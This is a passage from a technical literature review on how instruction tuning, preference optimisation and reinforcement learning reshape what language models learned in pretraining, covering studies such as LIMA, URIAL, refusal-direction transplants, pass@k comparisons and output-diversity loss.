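Much of what such a study would need already exists. Matlin and colleagues report results using question gradients from the instruction-tuned model, but they also calculated gradients on the base model as a check, and HCAI-Lab lists both sets of questions among its public files. Researchers running the study would have to score the same answer, word for word, on both models, because a base model writing its own response might continue the question instead of answering it. They would also have to include the fine-tuning curvature for the instruction-tuned model. Otherwise, the comparison would measure how post-training changed the question's gradient but not how much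 of each document's effect survived post-training.

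## Does instruction tuning teach new content or select from what pretraining taught?

No one has yet ranked the same pretraining documents for a base model and its chat version, so the evidence on what instruction tuning adds has to come from experiments that vary the fine-tuning data or compare the two models' predictions and internal states. Many of these experiments test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes as a dominant perspective on fine-tuning.

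### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed and named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They reasoned that if a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and post-training only teaches it which format to use with people, then a small set of examples should be enough to tune a strong base model.

They tested this on the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta. They used instruction tuning alone, without preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction supplied 750 of the examples. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered a wide range of subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

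Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the versions of other assistants available in April 2023, using 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's response in the remaining 57% of its comparisons with LIMA.

Most of these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of post-training, because each commercial model also had its own pretraining. The exception is the comparison with Alpaca 65B, which Zhou and colleagues built by tuning the same LLaMA model they used for LIMA on 52,000 examples. Workers tended to prefer LIMA, although Alpaca had 52 times as much fine-tuning data. The quality of LIMA's training responses may explain much of this preference. In a separate test, a smaller LLaMA model tuned on 2,000 unfiltered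 Stack Exchange answers was rated half a point lower on a six-point scale than one tuned on 2,000 filtered answers.

LIMA's thousand examples were enough to produce an assistant that people often liked. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts this, but the result doesn't show where the content of the answers came from, and preference is a poor test of correctness. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K. GPT-4o, judging with LIMA's own prompt, preferred the LIMA-trained copy on 84.4% of the test problems and the maths-trained copy on 0.24%. But the LIMA-trained copy solved only 14.7% of the problems, while the maths-trained copy solved 46.5%. The judge did favour the more accurate copy on questions that required combining two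 facts.

### Comparing predictions token by token

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* provides more direct evidence. In its main test, the chat model answers a question, choosing its most probable token at every step. The researchers then give the base model the question and the answer up to some position, and check how highly it ranks the chat model's next token. They call the position unshifted if that token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

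Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and at 92.2% the chat model's token was among the base model's top three. These averages leave 7.8% of positions shifted, slightly more than the 5% to 7% the paper reports for the three pairs of models it compared. The shifted tokens were mostly words that set a tone or organise the text, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", and words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about dogs, the word "Chihuahua" and the details of the breed's weight and length were mostly at unshifted positions. Shifts were most common at the start of an answer.

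This suggests that the base model already had the content. But at every position it was continuing text that the chat model had begun. Given only the question, the base model might have written more questions, but after "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is by far the most likely continuation. The test shows what the base model can do once the chat model has started the answer, and the shifted tokens make up much of that start.

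Changing a small share of tokens can still have a large effect. If 7.8% of positions shift, an answer of 250 tokens has about 20 shifted positions, and a single "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured the importance of such positions by swapping tokens between a base model and a version trained with RLVR. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's choices into the base model's solutions gradually recovered the improvement on maths problems. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions removed that improvement. Instruction tuning changed the same base model's predictions at many more positions than RLVR did.

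The kinds of words that shift are better evidence for the hypothesis than the number of words that shift. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same test to models trained on reasoning problems and also found that a substantial part of the shift after instruction tuning concerned phrasing and presentation.

In a second experiment in *The Unlocking Spell*, base models wrote whole answers themselves. The method, called URIAL, gives them a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens containing a general description of an assistant and three sample exchanges. OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality and three other qualities. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version, but Llama-2-7B scored lower with the prompt (4.33) than its chat version did (4.47). Since no weights changed, nearly all the content of the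 base models' answers must have come from pretraining. For everyday questions, this is the best evidence that instruction tuning selects from what pretraining taught. The evidence is weaker for mathematics and programming, where, according to the paper, models may still need fine-tuning.

### Where more training keeps helping

Raghavendra and colleagues concentrated on such tasks. They fine-tuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that require several steps. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

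$$P\propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by $10^{1/5}$, or about 1.6. The curve can describe only the range they measured, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but within that range a thousand examples did not exhaust the improvement. Models that did better with few examples also did better with many, so pretraining still had a large influence on the result.

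Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors that remained after training on 0, 100, 1,000 and all the available examples. Formatting errors fell quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. The quick fall in formatting errors matches half of the hypothesis, that models learn a format from very little data. The other half is harder to judge because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model that makes fewer reasoning errors may have learned to reason better or to apply more reliably what it could already do.

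*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) addresses that ambiguity by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. If fine-tuning only made existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up with enough attempts. It didn't, even at the largest number the researchers tried. On some tasks that the base model never solved, the fine-tuned model's success rate reached 53.1% or 67.2%. This is strong evidence of new ability, at least within that number of attempts.

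Pretraining is easier to rule out as the source when the content is factual. Raghavendra and colleagues compiled 100 news events from after March 2023, when the training data of Llama-3 8B ends. Each event had a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They fine-tuned the base model to respond to the direct questions with the event and the answer. Its accuracy on the two-step questions, which were not in the fine-tuning data, rose from 12% to 37%. Instruction tuning had therefore added content that the model could use to answer new questions, although fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also encourage a model to invent others.

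The researchers repeated this with a copy that had first trained on older two-step questions. Fine-tuning on the new events raised its score from 27% to 55%, which they interpret as a better ability to absorb new knowledge. But the copy's lead over the base model grew only from 15 points to 18, so the fine-tuning results give little support for that interpretation. The evidence is stronger when the event is in the prompt, where the copy answered 71% of the two-step questions and the base model answered 34%.

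### How much a new output layer can do

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. A language model turns its input into a vector $h$, and its last layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything that produces $h$ in the base model and trained only a change $\Delta W$ to the last layer, so that the scores

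$$(W+\Delta W)\,h$$

gave next-token probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's. The new layer can choose different words from what the base model has already worked out, but it cannot change how the model works things out. They define whatever it recovers as superficial knowledge.

They applied this to two sizes of Llama-2. TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and the harm score rates answers to dangerous requests.

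| Test | Size | Base model | Base model with new last layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K, correct | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 7B | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 13B | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

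The new layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety but less than 60% of the improvement in mathematics. On TruthfulQA, it fell clearly short of the full improvement in the larger model but almost matched it in the smaller one, so the evidence of a deeper change is less consistent on that benchmark.

One maths problem was to find the total price of three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new last layer, it worked step by step and found the right subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Choosing different words was enough to produce a better method, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Chen and colleagues conclude from the wrong sum that the chat model integrates information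 in a way the base model doesn't. The wrong sum could also be a slip that the base model would avoid on another attempt.

### Measuring the missing information

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute much of the disagreement to the undefined terms in the original hypothesis, such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replace them with a quantity of information. Let $T$ be a task, such as solving school maths problems, and let $\delta$ be a target score. The complexity of the task is the length in bits of the shortest computer program $P$ that reaches the target:

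$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}.$$

If the program can also use a pretrained model with weights $\theta$, and the model's length doesn't count, the measure becomes the conditional complexity $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks have a high $C(T_\delta)$ and a low $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$. For example, a program that solves maths problems from scratch would have to be very long because it must handle both English and arithmetic, but a short program might be enough if it can use a pretrained model.

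No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds, which correspond to three older arguments for the hypothesis:

- a program containing a few training examples, on which it fine-tunes the model before answering (few examples are enough);
- a program containing a small set of additional weights (few parameters need to change);
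- a program containing a prompt (no parameters need to change).

They used the pretrained model to compress the examples and prompts. The compressed length of a text is about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to it. Likely text therefore adds little to the program's length, while a fact the model assigns a low probability adds more.

The researchers tested SmolLM3 3B, a small open model, and two sizes of Olmo 3. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. The three older arguments applied at different program lengths. Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium lengths, and additional weights for the longest.

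This also explains how Raghavendra and colleagues could find steady improvement without contradicting the new form of the hypothesis. The definition includes a target score, and a higher target can require more information. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. Even the full set of maths training examples comes to about $3\times10^7$ bits, less than four megabytes, which is small compared with a model of several billion weights. The rising curve on GSM8K counts against the hypothesis under Raghavendra and colleagues' definition, which treats an ability as already learned only if a few examples bring the model close to its best performance. The same curve supports the hypothesis under Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the examples contain little information.

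The gap that Chen and colleagues found also depends on their definition, which counts an ability as superficial only if a new last layer can bring it out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason for this restriction, and found that training the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave neither short programs nor high scores. The last layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, far more numbers than a prompt or a few examples contain. So a large change to the last layer could fail where a much smaller change elsewhere would succeed.

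But a short program doesn't prove that the content came from pretraining. Suppose each of Raghavendra and colleagues' 100 news questions has one right answer among a million possible names. Specifying one name takes about 20 bits, so all the answers take about 2,000, plus some more to match them to the questions. A program shorter than the one that raised Olmo 3's maths score could then teach the model a hundred facts it had never seen. Those facts would count as an addition by the test of removing the examples and training again. Task complexity measures how much information the model was missing, which can be small even when all of it is new.

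Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after full post-training. Their best score from pretrained SmolLM3 on GSM8K was 58.4%, which took a program of about six gigabytes. After post-training, the model reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about $10^4$ bits made hardly any difference. They conclude that post-training makes abilities from pretraining far easier to access. However, the post-training data included the GSM8K training set, which may account for part of the effect. The final score is also 24 points above their best from the pretrained model, so either their search missed better programs or post-training added some of the ability.

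### Facts, truth and refusal inside the model

Looking inside the two models can show whether post-training reuses what pretraining taught. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, first examined where models store facts. They gave a model two statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. While the model processed the false statement, they replaced its hidden state (the vector that one layer passes to the next) at a single layer and token with the hidden state from the true one. If the model's answer moved towards "true", that position carried the relevant knowledge. They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the knowledge was stored.

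For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of the base and instruction-tuned models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, one of which came from fine-tuning data. The researchers had set the lower half of the range of values to zero, which makes agreement easier, but the important positions clearly coincided. When they transplanted hidden states between the models, states from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but transplants in the opposite direction often failed. Post-training thus seems to have kept the old representations of facts and developed some new ones.

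Fine-tuning could make a model less sure of a fact, such as the area of a lake, while the relevant positions stayed the same. The maps are therefore compatible with the loss of factual recall that Khalil and Mourad measured in gemma-3-27b.

Du and colleagues next looked for a direction that represents truth by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. On the instruction-tuned model, a classifier using the base model's direction was about as accurate as one using the tuned model's own direction, with differences of less than four percentage points on six sets of statements. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also switched the tuned model's answers between "true" and "false" about as well as adding or subtracting its own direction.

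For refusal, however, the base model's direction had much less effect than the instruction-tuned model's own. The researchers computed both directions in the same way as before, from harmful and harmless requests. The instruction-tuned Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction lowered this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. The difference was smaller in the model that had instruction tuning alone, where adding the base model's direction still caused it to refuse 85% of harmless requests.

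Chen and colleagues' results might suggest the opposite, since a new last layer fully reproduced the chat model's safety behaviour. The two studies used different generations of Llama, but their findings are compatible. A last layer trained on the chat model's answers can produce refusals even if the base model has no refusal direction that works in the chat model. So refusal can be easy to implement even if post-training largely had to supply it, or at least reorganise it. For facts and truth, the same experiments found that post-training mostly reused what the base model had already learned.

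### When pretraining has formed the ability

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, used a simpler change to test what a model already contains. They trained one vector for each layer and added it to the layer's hidden state. Because the vector is the same for every input, any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from computations that the original model performs. They compared this with LoRA, a common method that trains small additional matrices and can therefore shift the hidden state differently for each input.

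Across 17 tasks and 18 models, most of them already instruction-tuned, average accuracy was 62.0% without adaptation, 74.6% with the shift and 74.5% with LoRA. On one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the shift required training about 40,000 parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. The tasks had fixed sets of labelled answers, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer with the right label.

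The researchers take the success of a constant shift as a sign that the model already had the ability. They included two tasks that no model could know from pretraining, a cipher and a table assigning arbitrary answers to words. When they kept only the part of a trained LoRA that was the same for every input, 74% of the improvement remained on these tasks, compared with 92% on rules the model could already follow, such as copying the input. But a shift trained directly on the cipher or the table did as well as LoRA. The base model could already use a table, and the trained vectors stored the table's contents. A constant shift can therefore add content, so its success is convincing evidence of selection only when it works on new inputs whose answers the training examples do not determine.

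With that qualification, the method shows when different abilities become available. Gröger and colleagues applied it to 15 versions of OLMo-2-7B, from early pretraining to the finished chat model. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a shift already raised text-classification accuracy from 57% to 86%. On science questions and several other kinds of task, adapted models did no better than always giving the most common answer until 105 billion tokens. Once an ability had appeared, the shift also brought it out in every later version, including the post-trained ones.

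They also trained the model to write in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 of them and a constant shift with only 7 or 8, while the part of LoRA's change that was the same for every input produced none. After 105 billion tokens, the constant shift produced 38 to 41 scripts, about as many as LoRA. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model something new when applied early in pretraining, but only to have selected what the model had already learned when applied later.

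## What do preference optimisation and reinforcement learning do to the patterns learned in pretraining?

Unlike instruction tuning, RLHF and RLVR train a model on responses it generates itself. In theory, these methods and DPO only change how often the model gives answers it could already give. Experiments mostly confirm that reinforcement learning relies on patterns the model already has. But it can also remove patterns that should remain in theory and, under some conditions, create new ones.

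### Reweighting by reward

The reweighting formula follows directly from the RLHF objective. For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(p)=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}=-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The terms $p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution $p^*$. The objective then becomes

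$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

Training cannot change $Z$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p=p^*$. The best model is therefore $p^*$, which multiplies each old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and these earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

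| Answer | Probability before | Reward | After, with β = 1 | After, with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each product by their sum gives the probabilities in the table. An answer with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero, since any multiple of zero is zero. C has the highest reward, but B stays ahead of it because B started out three times as likely. C overtakes B when $e^{1/\beta}$ exceeds 3, which happens when β falls below 0.91.

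In RLVR, the reward is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, so every correct response gets the same multiplier. Ideal training would make correct responses more common without changing their proportions relative to each other. If the model used one valid method three times as often as another before training, it would still do so afterwards. Ideal training also couldn't make any problem harder for the model to solve.

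Real training departs from this ideal for several reasons. The derivation chooses the best probabilities for each prompt separately, whereas a model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that helps with one can do harm on another. Training also sees only the responses that the model happens to sample. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, draws a group of responses to each prompt and gives response $i$ the weight

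$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If one response in a group of eight is correct, it gets a weight of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that prompt. For a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, all eight responses are wrong in 85% of groups.

Many developers also set β close to zero or drop the penalty. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct responses earns the maximum reward, so which ones the model keeps producing depends on the course of training. DPO also departs from the ideal because it learns only from a fixed set of preference pairs.

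### Pretraining on a known mixture

Researchers need a base model whose data they know to see which pretraining patterns reinforcement learning amplifies. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters, on mathematical documents and up to three collections of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in code, each with its own recognisable conventions, while the solutions in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language, so the researchers could tell which collection a model was imitating. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K's school maths questions.

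In nearly every run, the model soon wrote almost all its solutions in the style of one collection. One 150-million-parameter model was pretrained on TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of its solutions followed OpenMathInstruct1's style and 28% followed TinyGSM's. Within one pass over the questions, it had switched to TinyGSM's style.

The ideal formula keeps correct solutions in proportion, so it doesn't obviously predict such a takeover. But a model may commit to a style in its first few tokens, before it has worked anything out. If training can change only how often the model uses each style, the relevant reward is the style's average accuracy, and the formula multiplies the style's share by $e^{\text{accuracy}/\beta}$. The researchers compared β values of 0.001 and 0.01 on a model pretrained on all three collections. At 0.001, a one-percentage-point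 advantage in accuracy gives a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is more than enough to overcome a lead of 62 to 28. At 0.01, the factor is only 2.7. This fits the result that, with the larger penalty, the model still preferred TinyGSM's style but kept some solutions in ordinary language.

The explanation fails for another of Zhao and colleagues' models, which was pretrained with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, it used the two styles in similar proportions to the earlier base model, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate than its OpenMathInstruct1 ones. Yet reinforcement learning made it use OpenMathInstruct1's style almost exclusively, and it ended up less accurate than the model with half as much of that data. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reinforcement learning.

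This pair of runs is direct evidence that the final model's behaviour depends on pretraining data, since the researchers changed that data and trained again. It also shows that sampling from a base model may not reveal which of its patterns will dominate after post-training. The result also depends on model size. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three collections ended up mostly using ordinary language, which had been its rarest style and less accurate than TinyGSM's, whereas the smaller model trained on the same data ended up mostly using TinyGSM's style.

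Reinforcement learning did more than choose a style, since even a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone became more accurate. That model's code also settled on consistent conventions, down to the type of quotation mark. The 1-billion-parameter models also improved on MATH-500, a harder test that was not part of the reinforcement learning. After the same reinforcement learning, models that had seen OpenMathInstruct2 in pretraining gained about 10 percentage points, while the others gained only 4 or 5. These models are very small and were trained almost entirely on mathematics, and a general web corpus doesn't divide so neatly into styles.

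### One attempt or 256

Giving the base model many attempts, as *Finetuning with Sampling* did, can also help to show whether reinforcement learning adds ability. Researchers usually score such tests with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-s)^k$. In practice, they draw $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ responses picked from the $n$ include a correct one:

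$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After RLVR, the model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. The average pass@1 has risen from 0.02 to 0.45. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model scores $1-0.98^{256}$, or 0.99, while the trained model scores 0.50. The base model scores higher from 35 attempts onward. The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, even though the base model can solve more problems.

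*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but their starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of these.

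Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model sometimes solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. They conclude that current RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce but doesn't teach it new ways to reason. By contrast, a model of similar size that was instruction-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts both had. Text from a stronger model can supply solutions that the base model couldn't produce itself.

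Their more controlled experiments give less support to the claim that RLVR reduces the range of problems a model can solve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level maths problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH500.

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
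| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the model had made most of its gain in single-attempt accuracy and lost less than a point of coverage on Omni-MATH. Three of the five other algorithms tested finished with slightly higher coverage than the base model on that benchmark. Coverage fell clearly only with further training, which did little for single-attempt accuracy. Under the ideal formula, this loss should not occur. A plausible cause is that problems the model rarely solves produce no signal in most groups, while training on easier ones keeps changing the weights.

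The KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Echo Chamber*, the larger penalty kept pass@64 stable, but when Yue and colleagues added a small penalty to GRPO, pass@128 was much lower than without one.

### Choosing a method for each problem

Amplification describes how the outputs change, but not why. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) propose that it is a side effect of learning which method suits which problem. They tested this with arithmetic modulo 11, replacing the numbers with scrambled symbols so that the model's earlier practice would help little. In evaluation problems, the model is given a starting value and a list of operations and must find the result. In inversion problems, it is given the result instead and must find the starting value. The model can work forwards, applying the operations in order, or backwards, undoing them from the end.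 Working forwards suits evaluation, and working backwards suits inversion.

The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with two to five operations. The first copy saw solutions that worked only forwards, the second saw solutions that worked only backwards, and the third saw solutions in a direction chosen at random. They then trained each copy with GRPO on problems with six to nine operations. The table gives accuracy on these longer problems.

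| Solutions in the fine-tuning data | Evaluation, before RL | Evaluation, after RL | Inversion, before RL | Inversion, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

Reinforcement learning did almost nothing for a type of problem unless the model already knew the suitable method. The copy of the model that already knew both methods learned within about 40 training steps to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. When evaluation problems made up 75% or 90% of the mix, the share of forward solutions rose to match. The model had learned to match the method to the problem, though someone who only counted solutions would have concluded that it was amplifying forward reasoning.

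The takeovers in *Echo Chamber* may be the same process in a simpler setting. GSM8K contains one broad kind of problem, so one style can work best for nearly all of its questions.

The backwards-only copy also improved on inversion problems, from 38.9% to 96.0%. It had only one method, so it improved by carrying out that method better, not by selecting among methods. This required training on harder problems, whereas reinforcement learning on problems with two to five operations lowered the same score to 25.6%. The methods in this experiment came from instruction tuning, not pretraining, so reinforcement learning can select from anything an earlier stage has taught.

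### When new combinations appear

One of the two main replies to the claim that RLVR adds no ability is that longer training on hard problems can produce new abilities. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025) as apparent evidence of this, though they saw nothing similar themselves. Training time alone cannot explain the apparent gains, because coverage shrank during the longer runs on Omni-MATH. The choice of problems may matter more.

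The other reply concerns skills that the model has but has never combined. According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions such as $f$ and $g$ but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the opposite when they linked arithmetic problems so that each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement unless the fine-tuning data included chains of two problems, even though the model could solve each problem separately. With those examples, it extended the skill to chains of three to five.

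Qu suggests an explanation that could reconcile these results. The outcome depends on whether the model ever produces a complete correct solution during training, which researchers can estimate beforehand by sampling from the model. Qu tested this idea with two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit and keeping only the last digit of the sum. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly but saw no problems that mixed them. None of the models solved any of 150 mixed problems, with 64 attempts at each problem.

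The same reinforcement learning then left two of the models at zero and raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to 47.6% accuracy with a single attempt. Before reinforcement learning, the models had not differed on the test problems, but they did differ in the training logs, where Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Gemma therefore improved even though its initial successes may have been as rare as one in 21,000 responses.

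A few worked examples were enough to help the others. After training on 100 mixed problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 18.0% of the test problems within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised this coverage to 48.2%, contrary to the pattern that Yue and colleagues reported. After training on 300 examples, the model solved 75.1% with one attempt and 89.3% within 64. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 98.8% and 100%, so it improved the single-attempt score more. How often the starting model succeeds can therefore affect whether reinforcement learning seems to add ability or only to make existing ability reliable.

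This supports what the formula implies about answers with zero probability. However, because the weights are shared, a success on one problem can make correct answers more likely on others where the model has never produced any. So reinforcement learning can extend a solution to new problems, but it needs at least an occasional success to start from. Qu's experiment was small, used an artificial task, and did not establish that testing the separate skills improves the prediction. Qu reports that Bansal and colleagues (2026) found that the preceding stage also matters in larger-scale training. Reinforcement learning directly on pretraining checkpoints could improve both single-attempt accuracy and coverage, but after instruction tuning it tended to concentrate the model's responses.

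### Where the variety is lost

So instruction tuning may have removed many alternatives before reinforcement learning begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and averaged the distances between the vectors. The prompts came from 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries and stories.

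The Think versions learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models, while the Instruct versions learned from more varied sources. Both then went through DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero versions skipped instruction tuning and DPO. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Versions | Instruction tuning | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
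|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from instruction tuning. DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, presumably because Think had little left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO provides only a weak training signal when the preferred and rejected responses both resemble what the model already writes, but they didn't test this. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction data, because Instruct's tuning started from the tuned Think model, which had already lost 62 points. Instruct's 38-point loss is therefore a partial recovery.

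The post-trained models' wording was often at least as varied as the base model's, but their answers became more similar in meaning. Making the Think models answer without reasoning first did not restore the variety in meaning, so the cause lies in the weights rather than the reasoning format.

Some of the variety is lost because the model makes fewer errors, and wrong answers differ from one another in many ways. The base model got about 56% of GSM8K problems right on one attempt, compared with 93% for Think. When the researchers compared only correct responses, 57% to 64% of the loss of variety remained on mathematics, 83% on a test of following instructions, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. RL-Zero's figure of 93% may partly reflect varied wrong answers, since those versions solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems.

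This loss of diversity makes it less useful to sample several answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on GSM8K by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all alike. Think's and Instruct's stories were 63% less diverse than the base model's, but an AI judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### Staying close to the starting model

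RL-Zero's high diversity and studies of forgetting both suggest that reinforcement learning disturbs a model less than instruction tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each method on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings for both methods so that they could compare them at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on the unrelated benchmarks, while instruction tuning lowered them much more.

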